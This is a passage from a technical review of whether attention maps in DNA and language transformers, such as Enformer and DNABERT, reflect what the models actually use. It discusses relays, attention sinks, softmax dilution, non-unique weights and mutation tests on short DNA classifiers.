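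Flow also becomes impractical on long inputs. Its running time grows with the fourth power of the input length, compared with the square for rollout. Going from a 20-word sentence to Enformer's 1,536 bins would multiply the work by about 5,900 for rollout and 35 million for flow. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) omits flow from its experiments because of the computation it requires.

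### Removing the content and keeping the weights

Value Zeroing, a method from *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), measures how much position i's output in a layer depends on position j, instead of inferring this from the attention weights. It sets j's value vector to zero in every head of the layer, recomputes i's output, and takes the cosine distance between the old and new outputs as the score. The queries and keys stay the same, so the attention weights don't change. The recomputed output passes through the residual connection and also through the layer's feed-forward part, which rollout leaves out.

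In the three-position example from the first section, zeroing the enhancer's value would lower the output by 2.00, its full contribution, while altering its letters would lower the output by 1.05.

In the relay network, Value Zeroing scores show that the read-out takes everything from the relay in layer 2, and that the relay takes everything from the source in layer 1. Chaining the two scores leads back to the source. The layer 2 scores alone would still highlight the relay, which is correct because they measure transfer between vectors, not where the content originated.

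The researchers tested Value Zeroing on BERT, the 12-layer language model on which DNABERT is modelled. They used sentences in which one cue word settles the grammar. In "The pictures of Martha [blank] not disgust Anne", the plural "pictures" calls for "do" rather than "does". BERT chose correctly in 96% of cases, so it must have used the cue words. But in every layer, its attention weights at the blank identified the cue word less well than random scores did. Value Zeroing identified it better than the other methods that score how a layer mixes information.

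To test faithfulness, they blanked out each word, measured how much the prediction changed, and compared these changes with each method's scores, combined over all layers. Value Zeroing's scores had a rank correlation of 0.26 with these changes, and 0.31 after further training on the task. Both correlations were modest but higher than those of any other method in the comparison.

In the comparison, attention weights combined by rollout had correlations of −0.10 and −0.07. Abnar and Zuidema had found a correlation of 0.71 for rollout on a closely related grammatical task. But their network had half as many layers and they had trained it only for that task, so their result is a poor guide to how rollout performs on a large pretrained model. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* calls rollout's equal weighting of attention and residual connections unjustified, but the experiment doesn't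 isolate this as the cause of the low correlations.

Value Zeroing needs more computation than reading off the attention weights. Scoring every pair of bins in Enformer would require recomputing each layer 1,536 times, a total of 16,896 layer computations for one stretch of DNA. The published tests cover only text.

### How strongly tokens mix

The relay network is an extreme case that says nothing about how often real networks behave this way. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured the mixing in BERT on 408 inputs of 26 to 92 tokens. They took the gradient of each vector inside the network with respect to every input token. If e_j is the vector at position j in some layer and x_i is input token i, the share of token i in that vector is

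c_ij = ‖∂e_j/∂x_i‖ / Σ_k ‖∂e_j/∂x_k‖

where the double bars denote the length of the gradient. The shares for each vector add up to 1.

After the first layer, a token contributed a median of 30.6% of the vector at its own position. This share fell to 14.4% after the sixth layer and 10.7% after the twelfth. An even split among the 58 tokens in an average input would give each about 1.7%, so the original token still contributed much more than a typical other token. In the first three layers, it was always the largest single contributor. Another token contributed more at 18% of positions by the sixth layer and at 30% in the last two layers.

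Most of the mixing was local. The nearest neighbours contributed the most to a vector at every depth, although the contribution from tokens more than ten positions away grew in the deeper layers. Nothing in the design of attention favours neighbours, so BERT must have learned this from its training text. Local mixing does limited harm to a map, because a peak that is off by a word or two still points a reader to the right phrase.

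The special token that BERT places at the start of its input is an exception to the local pattern. Most of its content came from around the boundary between the input's two sentences, roughly 30 positions away. Classifiers built on BERT make their predictions at this token, so locality does less to keep a map of its attention accurate than an average over all positions would suggest.

### The reply that tokens stay identifiable

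Brunner and colleagues also provide the best argument for reading the maps in the ordinary way. They trained a linear transformation to turn each vector back into its input token, then looked for the closest match among the tokens of the same input. This still identified 93% of tokens correctly in the last layer. If a vector can still be matched to its own word, labelling its attention weight with that word seems reasonable.

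The high recovery rate shows that mixing doesn't erase a position's own content. But the lookup needs little information to pick one token from a few dozen candidates. In the last layer, another token contributed more than the original at 30% of positions, while the lookup failed at only 7%, so at least 23% of positions were identifiable despite another token's larger contribution.

Information can be present in a vector without later layers using it. The relay at position 60 keeps its first entry unchanged throughout, so a lookup would identify it perfectly, but layer 2 reads a different entry. Brunner and colleagues doubt whether identifiability is enough to equate a vector with its word, which is why they measured the shares.

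### When the last position holds the answer

Training can also move the evidence away from the word that supplied it. Snell, Zhong and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns* with a toy task for a recurrent network. Each input is a sequence of 40 numbers between 1 and 40. A sequence is positive if it contains the number 1, the keyword, which appears exactly once in each positive sequence. The researchers fixed all attention weights at the same value during training, then calculated, for each position in the positive sequences, how strongly the classifier would favour the correct answer if it attended only there.

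Early in training, the keyword's own position gave the strongest evidence, followed by the position after it. After long training, the last position in the sequence gave by far the strongest evidence, and the keyword's position was no better than average. A recurrent network can detect the keyword and carry that information forward to the last position, which almost always comes after the keyword. Attention that weighted the strongest evidence most heavily would then highlight whichever number came last, on average about 20 positions from the keyword.

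Fixing the weights makes this outcome more likely than in ordinary training. If a network can adjust its attention, that attention may settle on the keyword early, while the evidence is still there, and then be less likely to shift away. Snell and colleagues find it useful to assume that the evidence from a word stays at that word's position while the network learns attention, and they present the toy task as an exception to this approximation.

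Results on real texts partly support them. In 62% of IMDB film reviews, the word with the largest gradient score was at one of the 5% of positions with the strongest evidence, compared with about 5% by chance, even though the researchers had again fixed the attention weights. In a collection of shorter film-review texts, the figure was 22%, compared with 8% by chance. Evidence often stays near its word, but a reader cannot assume this in any particular case.

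### Punctuation as a relay

More recent studies of language models have found candidates for relay positions in ordinary text. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) cites earlier findings that the vector at a full stop summarises the preceding sentence, and that the last token of a name collects information about the person or thing named. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) suggests a possible reason, hypothesising that common words with little meaning of their own must absorb information from their context before they can contribute to the output. If so, relays would tend to form where the input is least informative, and an attention peak there would look like noise to a reader.

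In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the preceding text each token's vectors contain. They trained a copy of the language model to reconstruct the earlier text from the vectors at a single token. In models from three families, the reconstructions were best from articles, other determiners and punctuation marks, and worst from nouns.

A vector can contain earlier text that the model never uses, as the entry on relays showed, so reconstructing that text from the vector isn't enough to identify a relay. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, directly tested whether three models use this information when answering questions about short sets of facts and rules. They replaced the vector at the full stop after "Dave is nice" with the vector from the full stop after "Ben is purple", then asked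 whether Ben is purple. The full stop is the same in both sentences, so any effect of the swap must come from information that reached it from elsewhere.

In GPT-2, an older and smaller model, the swap had the most effect at the fourth layer. In a DeepSeek model, the share of answers that followed the swapped-in sentence rose from about 20% to about 60% at layer 4 and then fell back. In Google's Gemma, the swap had almost no effect at any layer.

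Chauhan and colleagues also set to zero the vectors of either full stops and question marks or all other tokens. In five of GPT-2's 12 layers, the punctuation was both necessary and sufficient for correct answers. The same was true of one of DeepSeek's 24 layers and none of Gemma's. The question mark accounts for much of the result in GPT-2's late layers. It comes at the end of the question, where a model of this type normally produces its answer, so the results from those layers are weaker evidence of a relay than the results from swapping full stops. Relays therefore exist in some language models, but attention does not always produce them.

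Giving more attention to a token suspected of relaying information doesn't necessarily make it more useful. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* describes an experiment that added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks before the softmax, which raised their attention weights by 16 to 24%. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or the smaller of two Llama models, and in OPT-1.3B, gains at short distances and losses at longer ones roughly cancelled out. In a preliminary result, the larger Llama model's predictions got worse. The researchers conclude that such tokens contribute through what their vectors contain, and that the attention they receive is a poor measure of it. However, they confirmed the rise in attention only at a distance of five tokens, so the null results at longer distances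 are less certain.

### Whether distance makes relays more common

A long-range dependency does not require a relay in a network like Enformer, because the start site can attend to any bin directly. Recurrent networks, and transformers whose layers attend only within a short window, must relay distant information through intermediate positions. In networks with unrestricted attention, whether relays become more common with distance depends on training, and measurements have given conflicting results.

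The evidence from OPT-1.3B favours a link. The same 2026 experiments replaced either all prepositions within a given distance of a target word or the same number of content words. Replacing content words did more harm within five tokens, but within 50 tokens, replacing prepositions lowered the probability of the target by 0.094, compared with 0.063 for content words. GPT-2 and the smaller Llama model showed no such pattern, and results from repeated runs differed by up to a factor of two.

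Razzhigaev and colleagues deleted common function words and punctuation from two sets of questions, one that hides facts in about 4,000 tokens of text from books and one, MMLU, made up of short exam questions. For the Llama model with 3 billion parameters, accuracy fell from 0.420 to 0.322 on the long inputs and from 0.398 to 0.342 on the exam questions. For the other three models, the losses were about the same on both sets, at 0.044 to 0.081 on the long inputs and 0.040 to 0.079 on the exam questions, although the researchers describe the losses on long inputs as especially pronounced. Deleting these words also makes the text unlike anything in the training data, which could lower accuracy even if the deleted tokens relay no information.

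*Revisiting Long-context Modeling from Context Denoising Perspective* (2025) compares how well attention and an integrated-gradient measure of information flow locate critical tokens in a long context. When the researchers removed distracting material by hand, attention on the critical tokens rose about tenfold. Competition for attention could explain this rise as easily as relays could, since removing the distracting tokens frees their share of attention for the remaining tokens.

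None of these experiments used DNA, and most covered distances of a few dozen to a few hundred tokens. Even if relays are no more common over long distances, they can cause larger errors in a map. If an enhancer is 500 letters from the start site, a relay between them is at most four or five Enformer bins from the enhancer. At 50,000 letters, the relay could be tens of thousands of letters from the enhancer, and a laboratory that silenced the DNA under the attention peak would be testing the wrong stretch.

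## Why a large weight can carry little or nothing

A relay needs at least two attention layers, one to collect information and one to pass it on, but an attention map can also mislead within a single layer. The map doesn't show the size of the values, the softmax weights must sum to one even when no position is relevant, each weight depends on how many positions share that total, and different weights can give the same output. Longer inputs make only some of these problems worse.

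### Weight times value

A head's output is a weighted sum, so a position's contribution depends on its weight and on the vector that the weight multiplies. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output at position i as

y_i = Σ_j α_ij f(x_j)

where α_ij is the attention weight from position i to position j, and f(x_j) is the vector at position j after the value matrix and the head's output matrix have transformed it. They measure the contribution of position j by the length, or norm, of α_ij f(x_j).

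Suppose the attention weights from a start site are 0.7 for one region and 0.3 for another. If the first region's transformed vector has length 0.01 and the second's has length 2, their contributions have lengths 0.007 and 0.6. The map shows a weight more than twice as large for the first region, although the second contributes about 86 times as much.

Kobayashi and colleagues measured these vector lengths in BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. In an average head, the standard deviation was 22% of the mean, but in the head with the most variation, lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. A 22% correction would hardly change a peak several times higher than its surroundings, so the weight is a fair guide to the size of the contribution for most positions in most heads.

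Attention weight is a poor guide to how much a token contributes when the weight is very high. BERT gives large weights to the special token at the start of its input, to the separator token that closes each passage, and to punctuation. Kobayashi and colleagues found that these tokens mostly contribute little, because their vectors are short. For separators, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69, so the two largely cancel. The correlation was −0.34 for the starting token, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other tokens, which made up 89% of the vectors. This is consistent with an earlier finding they cite, that changing the weight on BERT's separators does not affect its predictions.

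Common words also had short vectors. A word's rarity correlated strongly with the length of its vector (rank correlation 0.75) but hardly at all with its attention weight (0.06). If a DNA network shortened the vectors of common repeats in the same way, its attention map would overstate their contribution, but the experiment covered only language. In a German–English translation model, the weighted lengths also matched words with their translations more accurately than the weights alone did.

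A norm leaves out a vector's direction, so it still does not measure model relevance. Long vectors from two positions can cancel each other, or later layers may not use them. A position that contributes nothing can also affect the output through its key, because removing it would shift its attention weight to other positions.

A longer input has more regions, and so more chances that one of them combines a large weight with a tiny transformed vector. But this does not make the weight on any particular region less reliable, because the transformed vector at a position does not depend on how many other positions the head attends to.

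### Why softmax needs somewhere to put its weight

Since e raised to any power is positive, softmax gives every position some weight, and the weights must add up to 1. A head's output is therefore always a weighted average of the values at those positions. In the three-position example from the first section, the values are 5 for the start site, 1 for its neighbour and 3 for the enhancer, so the output must lie between 1 and 5. If the best output for this head were 0, no choice of weights could produce it.

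The first three positions have scores of 0, 1 and 2. If we add a fourth with a score of 7 and a value of 0, it takes 99% of the weight, and the output falls from 2.69 to 0.027. This fourth position is an attention sink, and it effectively switches the head off. An attention map of this head would show nearly all the weight on a position that adds nothing to the output.

Deleting the sink from the map can introduce another error. If an analyst removes the fourth position and rescales the other weights to add up to 1, they return to their values before the sink was added: 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. The head then appears to attend strongly to the enhancer, although its output is almost zero. In an average over 88 matrices, a head that is switched off would count as much as a working one. The analyst can avoid this by leaving out the sink without rescaling the other weights, so the enhancer's weight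 stays at 0.007.

Ran-Milo (2026) proves in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that some tasks require a sink. In the paper's synthetic task, every sequence begins with a start token that has no content, and one later token is the trigger. At the trigger, the network must output the average of all the tokens so far except the start token. At every other position, it must output zero. A network with one softmax attention layer can make its worst error arbitrarily small only if, with high probability, it puts nearly all its weight on the start token at every non-trigger position. For deeper networks, Ran-Milo proves only that at least one layer must do this at at least one non-trigger position.

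The proof uses the fact that the same value matrix applies at positions with and without a trigger. If a position without a trigger gave an ordinary token substantial weight, that position's output could be near zero only if the matrix shrank the token almost to nothing. But the matrix also has to preserve the token's content for the average at the trigger.

ReLU attention sets negative scores to zero and does not force the weights to add up to 1, so a network using it can solve the task exactly with no weight on the start token. In Ran-Milo's experiments, trained softmax networks developed strong sinks and ReLU networks did not. The task is artificial, but he points to heads in language models that behave similarly. One head in Google's Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start token. A head in Llama 2 7B is active on computer code and attends to the first token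 on Wikipedia text.

### Where sinks form

Analysts can easily recognise a sink on a special token and leave that token out of the map, but a sink on a stretch of DNA would look like an important region. Much of the research on sinks concerns language models, where they usually fall on the first token, but it also gives several reasons to expect them on ordinary input.

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) trained models with and without a special token at the start. In models trained without one, the sink formed on whatever token came first and was only slightly weaker. When training had always included the special token, removing it afterwards also removed the sink, and the model performed much worse. DNA language models such as DNABERT-2 also add special tokens. Enformer's attention layers receive only bins of DNA, so any sink there would have to form on a bin.

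Several studies have found sinks away from the first position. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) notes that full stops and newlines can become sinks, with no fixed position. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) examined 11 model families and found further sinks that arise mainly in the middle layers, last for a varying number of layers, and attract significant attention, though less than the main sink. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) reports that the type of token determines the sink in the translation model NLLB-200. The tag that names the language consistently receives high attention, and punctuation marks receive attention in proportion to their frequency in the training text.

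A token's meaning seems to have little to do with whether it becomes an attention sink. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted the same token at a chosen position throughout training to see where the sink would form. When that position was more than about 16 tokens from the start, the first token was the sink again. The values of sink tokens also varied much less than those of other tokens, so a sink can add little that is specific to the input.

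The closest parallel to a misleading biological map comes from models that process images together with text. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) found sinks among the image tokens of seven out of ten such models, where they received between a quarter and four-fifths of all the attention on the image. In one 8-billion-parameter model, an average of 3.9 sinks per image received 66% of that attention, each with more than 1,200 times an even share. A map of that model would mark a few bright patches that carry little information about the image's content. The other three models had almost no such concentration, and whether sinks appeared depended largely on the language model each system was built on. Softmax alone therefore does not guarantee sinks among the meaningful parts of an input.

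Nearly every position attends to a sink, which produces a bright vertical line in the full attention matrix. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) finds sinks by adding up the attention that each token receives from all the others. The HNRNPA1 map contains only the row for the start site, so it cannot show whether a highlighted bin matters to this gene or receives attention from nearly every position. The rows for unrelated positions in the same input would show which is the case.

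Ran-Milo's proof covers any sequence of four or more tokens, so a sink does not need a long input. A long input also does not weaken a sink much. If all other positions have a score of 0, a sink needs a score of 9.2 to hold 99% of the weight among 100 positions and 11.9 among 1,536. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* explains sinks as a way to limit how much information mixes between positions. If so, longer inputs might need stronger sinks because there is more to mix.

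### A start token that carries the answer

A large weight on a special token sometimes carries information. *Retrieval and competition* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) traced how ESM2-8M, a small protein language model, predicts a protein's first amino acid. Cells begin almost every protein with methionine, although they often remove it later. When the researchers hid the first amino acid, the model usually predicted methionine, even for most of 500 proteins that begin with something else.

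The prediction depends on one head in the last of the six layers. At the hidden position, this head attends almost exclusively to the special token at the start of the sequence, which users of such models often discard. The prediction relies on that token's values, although the usual reading would treat this attention as a sink. When Jedryszek and Crook removed the start token's values from all the main heads involved, the share of test proteins for which the model predicted methionine fell from 100% to 1.8%. When they removed the values from all of these heads except the last-layer one, the share was still 82.5%. Keeping the start token's values and removing those of every other token left the predictions intact.

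So the large weight correctly shows what the model uses here, and an analyst who deleted special tokens from the map would remove the main source of the prediction. But the weight gives no evidence about the protein, because the start token is the same in every sequence and its vector was effectively the same whichever position the researchers hid. The model retrieves the general rule that proteins begin with methionine.

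The amino acids still matter, through other heads that compete with this one. In a chain of only alanine, support for methionine stayed roughly constant while support for alanine grew with chain length and overtook it at about nine or ten residues. Jedryszek and Crook leave open whether larger protein models work the same way. The ESM2-8M results show that attention weight alone cannot distinguish an empty sink from a token that supplies the answer, whereas removing the values can.

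### More positions, smaller weights

Softmax divides by a sum that includes a positive term for every position, so each added position lowers all the existing weights. This effect is called softmax dilution. Suppose one region has a score of 5 and all others have a score of 0. Since e⁵ is about 148, the region's weight among n positions is 148/(148 + n − 1), which is 0.60 for 100 positions and 0.088 for 1,536, the number of bins in Enformer.

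Despite the drop, the region still has 148 times the weight of any other position. Relative to an even share, its weight is higher in the longer input (135 times) than in the shorter one (60 times). A reader who looks for the tallest bar will find the region in both cases.

Dilution also affects what the network computes. If the region's value is 1 and all other values are 0, the output falls with the weight from 0.60 to 0.088, so the lower weight correctly reflects a smaller contribution. Training can compensate by raising the region's score. Among 1,536 positions, a score of 7.7 instead of 5 would restore the weight to 0.60.

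The smaller weights mislead when an analyst applies a fixed threshold. If any weight above 0.1 counts as important, the region would pass among 100 positions but fail among 1,536. A threshold set as a multiple of the even share (one divided by the number of positions) avoids this problem.

Adding up weights over regions of different sizes can also mislead. In the longer input, each background bin has a weight of about 0.0006, so a region of 200 bins adds up to 0.12, more than the 0.088 of the one bin that stands out. All the background bins together have 91% of the weight, compared with 40% when there are only 100 positions. A network may therefore give most of its attention to distant DNA only because there are many distant bins. Avsec and colleagues avoided this problem when scoring enhancers because all their windows had the same width.

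Noise is the more serious problem. Suppose the background scores are drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The more background positions there are, the more likely it is that one of them has a score above 5 by chance.

| Positions | Weight without noise | Multiple of the even share | Chance of ranking first with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 60 | 54% |
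| 512 | 0.23 | 115 | 4% |
| 1,536 | 0.088 | 135 | 0.007% |

With a standard deviation of 1, the region would still rank first among 1,536 positions more than 99.9% of the time. The effect of noise on the ranking depends on how far the relevant score is above the noise. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so it does not cause the change in ranking, and a map of the raw scores would have the same wrong peak. The wrong peak may also accurately reflect what the model uses, because a bin that ranks first by chance still contributes to the output if its value is substantial. The map misrepresents the model only if that bin's value is small or irrelevant to the prediction.

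### Different weights, same output

If three positions have the values 0, 1 and 2, the weights (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0) both give an output of 1, although the first map highlights the two ends and the second highlights only the middle. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, but (0.49, 0.02, 0.49) and (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) also both give 1.

Brunner and colleagues showed that such alternatives always exist when the input is long enough. Let n be the number of positions and d_v the number of entries in a value vector. The values form a table with n rows, of which at most d_v can be independent. When n is larger than d_v, some combinations of changes to the weights cancel out and leave the output unchanged. The changes must also add up to zero, to keep the total weight at 1, which uses up one more degree of freedom. This leaves at least

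n − d_v − 1

independent directions in which the weights can move without affecting the output. In the example, n is 3 and d_v is 1, so there is one direction: add any amount to both ends and subtract twice that amount from the middle. The weights must also stay positive, but since softmax weights always start above zero, a small enough move is always possible.

The minimum number of free directions rises by one with each position added to the input. BERT's value vectors have 64 entries, so a BERT head that attends to 512 tokens has at least 447 free directions. A head that attends to Enformer's 1,536 bins could have no free directions only if its value vectors had at least 1,535 entries.

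The number of directions in which the weights can move without changing the output does not determine how far they can move. If almost all the weight lies on one position, the weights can move far only if that position's value is close to a weighted average of other values, as 1 is the average of 0 and 2. A sharp peak is therefore much safer to interpret over a bin with an unusual value than over one whose value is close to such an average.

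To remove the ambiguity, Brunner and colleagues proposed effective attention, which subtracts the part of the weights that has no effect on the output by projecting each row of weights onto the directions that do affect it. On Wikipedia text, effective and ordinary attention were identical up to 64 tokens, as the theory requires, and their correlation fell as the inputs grew towards 128 tokens. Effective attention also removed BERT's large peak on separator tokens in the middle layers and a sharp peak on punctuation in the last layers. Kobayashi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the separators by measuring the vectors.

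Effective weights can be negative and need not add up to 1. In 2024, Naim and Asher proposed cleaned weights, called efficient attention, which can also be negative but do add up to 1. Each method considers all the weights it allows that give the same output and chooses the set with the smallest sum of squares.

| Weights in the network | Effective attention | Efficient attention |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0, 0.5) | (0, 0.2, 0.4) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) |
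| (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0.2, 0.4) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) |

Each method gives a unique answer, but that doesn't make the answer faithful. Efficient attention gives a third of the weight to a position whose value is 0. If new letters change the third value from 2 to 0 while the network's weights stay the same, the output falls by 1 with the weights (0.5, 0, 0.5) and does not change with (0, 1, 0). The original weights predict both results correctly. In both cases, effective attention incorrectly predicts a fall of 0.8 and efficient attention incorrectly predicts a fall of 0.67.

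The cleaned-up weights discard this information because they preserve only the output for the current input. A perturbation test measures the response to a different input, and two heads that produce the same output for the current input may respond differently to the new one. Naim and Asher argue that an explanation needs identifiable weights, since otherwise we cannot say that different weights would have changed the prediction. This is a fair objection to treating the weights themselves as the cause, but it does not show that the regions with high weights are irrelevant, because a trained network computes just one set of weights for any given input.

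### Whether a network could produce the other weights

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, object that Brunner and colleagues considered only how weights combine with values. The weights also have to come from queries and keys of limited size. If a key has d_k entries, the matrix of scores for all pairs of positions has rank at most d_k, meaning at most d_k of its rows are linearly independent. Many alternative weights would need a score matrix of higher rank, so queries and keys of that size could not produce them.

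They tested this on a transformer that classifies film reviews, with d_k equal to 64. For each sampled review of 66 to 128 tokens, they built 1,000 sets of random alternative weights that met all of Brunner and colleagues' conditions. Every set required a score matrix with rank equal to the number of tokens, which was always more than 64, so the head could not have produced any of them.

The result weakens the claim that a real network has infinitely many alternatives available, but the test used random alternatives, which are easy to rule out because a random matrix nearly always has full rank. It did not include a search for structured alternatives that would satisfy the rank limit. It also changed every row of the weights at once, whereas changing only one row, such as the row for a start site, can raise the rank by at most one. Bhardwaj and colleagues themselves conclude that the weights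 can still be non-unique.

They therefore changed the architecture. In one variant, each value vector has 512 entries, as many as the longest input has tokens, and the network adds the heads' outputs together instead of joining them end to end. Making the weights unique in this way did not reduce accuracy in classifying IMDB film reviews. With keys of 64 entries, the variant classified 87.7% of the reviews correctly, compared with 80.3% for the ordinary design. With single-entry keys, the figures were 88.8% and 88.4%.

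In theory, this variant should have had unique weights up to 512 tokens, but in the trained model they were unique only up to about 380. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that words in the same text resemble one another, so a longer text is more likely to contain a vector that is a combination of others. Their explanation is the most useful starting point for DNA, where related or repeated sequences are common.

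### The argument from correlated DNA

Wang and colleagues make the stronger claim that, in genomics, correlated inputs can make attention weights numerically unstable. The inputs are correlated because several positions in a DNA sequence may relate to the same biological feature. If they are right, a small change in the input or in training could move a peak from one region to another.

If some keys are linear combinations of others, the key matrix K does not have full rank, so KᵀK has an eigenvalue of zero and an infinite condition number. A condition number measures how much solving equations with a matrix can amplify a small error. Wang and colleagues infer from the infinite condition number that the attention weights may be numerically unstable.

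The inference would hold for linear regression, where correlated inputs are a well-known problem. Fitting a regression requires inverting such a matrix. If two inputs are identical, coefficients of 3 and 1 make the same predictions as coefficients of 100 and −96, and a little noise in the data can move the fit from one pair to the other.

Attention, however, never inverts the key matrix. It takes the dot product of each query with each key, divides by √d to get a score, and applies softmax to the scores. If a query changes by a small amount, each score changes by at most that amount times the length of the key, divided by √d. This limit is the same whether or not the keys resemble one another.

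Suppose we add a second enhancer to the three-position example, with the same key as the first, (1, 1, 1, 1). The scores become 0, 1, 2 and 2. Because their keys are identical, the two enhancers get equal weights of 0.399. Changing the last entry of one enhancer's key from 1 to 1.02 shifts the weights only slightly, to 0.402 for that enhancer and 0.398 for the other.

The rank condition also fails whenever an input has more positions than each key has entries, because at most d keys with d entries can be linearly independent. With four entries per key, for example, five positions are enough. By this argument, attention would be unstable on any long input, including random DNA with no correlated features, so the argument does not identify a problem specific to correlated sequences.

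Correlated inputs can still cause trouble in other ways, such as when similar keys split the weight between them. In the example, the first enhancer's weight fell from 0.665 to 0.399 when its copy was added, and with ten identical enhancers each would get 0.095. A fixed threshold could then miss all ten, even though together they hold 95% of the weight.

When two enhancers have similar values, attention weight can shift from one to the other with little effect on the head's output, as Bhardwaj and colleagues' explanation implies. If both have a value of 3, the output is the same whether each has a weight of 0.4 or one has 0.8 and the other none. Two training runs could therefore produce equally accurate networks whose maps highlight different enhancers. Each map might accurately reflect its own network, but neither would show which enhancer matters more in the cell. This is more likely with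 longer inputs, which can contain more stretches that resemble each other.

Only retraining experiments can show whether correlated inputs make attention scores unstable in practice. C.Origami's attention scores were more stable under retraining than its gradient-based scores, which is mildly reassuring. But Tan and colleagues did not analyze repeated or related DNA separately, so their result does not rule out instability in those sequences, where the inputs are correlated.

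## Tests on short DNA sequences

Relays, attention sinks and interchangeable weights can all occur in an input of a few hundred letters. Tests on classifiers that take only short DNA sequences can therefore show whether attention maps mislead even when no dependency can be very long.

### Mutating the letters with the highest attention

The most direct test is a small one on DNABERT, the model that reads DNA as overlapping k-mers. In *Transforming Genomic Interpretability*, Consens, Papernot and colleagues (2023) trained DNABERT further to recognise human promoters and, separately, human enhancers. They used six-letter k-mers and limited the input to 200 letters, less than two of Enformer's bins. The models correctly classified 93% of the promoter test set and 86% of the enhancer test set.

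They then took 500 test sequences from each class and scored every k-mer by several methods. For attention, they added up the softmax weights. They compared this with other methods, including GradCAM, which multiplies attention maps by the gradient of the output, and LRP. They took their form of LRP from *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, which adapts LRP to residual connections, matrix products and units with negative outputs. One variant combined the relevance from all layers, and another used only the last layer.

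They converted the k-mer scores into scores for single letters, then changed each of the top-ranked letters, up to 20 per sequence, to one of the other three at random. The more faithful the ranking, the faster accuracy should fall. Accuracy on entirely random sequences shows roughly how far it can fall.

| Class, as labelled by Consens and colleagues | Unaltered | Top 20 by attention changed | Top 20 by LRP changed | Random sequences |
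|---|---|---|---|---|
| TATA | 0.968 | 0.854 | 0.814 | 0.306 |
| Non-TATA | 0.878 | 0.788 | 0.784 | 0.678 |
| Enhancer | 0.876 | 0.512 | 0.490 | 0.386 |
| Non-enhancer | 0.870 | 0.852 | 0.838 | 0.620 |

For the TATA class, changing the 20 letters with the highest attention did no more damage than changing 20 letters at random. Changing the letters ranked highest by the all-layer LRP score consistently did more damage than random changes, with results outside the 95% confidence interval for random changes.

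On enhancers, attention nearly matched LRP. Changing a tenth of the letters, chosen by attention rank, produced 74% of the fall that random sequences produced, compared with 79% for LRP. Consens and colleagues count attention among the scores that best capture what the enhancer model uses. Distance cannot explain why attention did well on enhancers and badly on the other task, because both tasks used the same architecture and maximum input length.

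### How much the promoter result proves

The gap between attention and LRP on the TATA class is small. The model originally classified 484 of the 500 sequences correctly, and that number fell by 57 with changes based on the attention ranking and by 77 with changes based on the LRP ranking. The result is also slightly biased towards LRP, because each row of the table gives the better of two LRP variants. The comparison with random changes is stronger evidence against attention, but it also has problems.

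One possible explanation is that the promoter model may use information spread across the whole sequence. Changing 20 letters produced only 17% of the possible fall when attention ranked the letters and 23% when LRP did. Kurth, Yanez Sarmiento and Renard (2026) report in *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations of the Transformer-based Genome Language Model DNABERT-2* that G and C make up 62% of the letters in the dataset's promoter sequences and 48% in the others. A model that mostly counted Gs and Cs would depend little on any particular 20 letters, so even a faithful ranking would produce a smaller fall than on enhancers.

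Even then, a ranking could beat chance. In a promoter that is 62% G and C, changing 20 random letters lowers that share by about 1.6 percentage points on average, because some changes add a G or C. Changing only Gs and Cs would lower it by about 6.7 points. The promoters' composition therefore makes the test harder but does not fully explain attention's poor result.

The overlapping k-mers also give random changes an advantage. Since most letters belong to six k-mers, changing 20 adjacent letters alters 25 of the 195 k-mers in a sequence, while changing 20 letters at random alters about 92. If attention concentrated on one or two stretches, changing the letters chosen by attention would have altered far fewer k-mers than the random changes did. Consens and colleagues don't report how clustered the chosen letters were. A fairer comparison would use random stretches of matching length. LRP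 scores went through the same conversion from k-mers to letters and still beat random changes, so the overlap may not fully explain attention's result.

The class labels are a separate problem. The dataset contains no promoters with a TATA box, a short motif found in some promoters, although Consens and colleagues describe the task as telling promoters with the motif from promoters without it. According to *Genomic benchmarks* (Grešová, Martinek and colleagues, 2023), the two classes are promoters that lack a TATA box and random fragments of human genes taken from after the first exon. Grešová and colleagues also give the source of the enhancers as the FANTOM5 project, while Consens and colleagues name the VISTA database.

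In the table, the model assigned about two-thirds of random sequences to the class labelled non-TATA. Random DNA should resemble arbitrary gene fragments more than promoters, so the sequences labelled TATA are probably the promoters without a TATA box. If so, there is no reason to expect a TATA motif in the map, but the mutation test is unaffected because it uses only the model's predictions. The extracted motifs are also inconclusive. The best match was one family of zinc finger proteins for attention, another for last-layer LRP, and homeodomain proteins for all-layer LRP. Consens and colleagues left assessing the quality of these motifs to future work.

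In this workshop paper, Consens and colleagues tested one model on two tasks, and they call their results preliminary. They say larger datasets, longer sequences and more mutations are needed to find out whether attention truly cannot do better than random changes. The paper is good evidence that attention can perform poorly on short DNA sequences, but only weak evidence about how often this happens.

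### Relevance on tokens that contain no DNA

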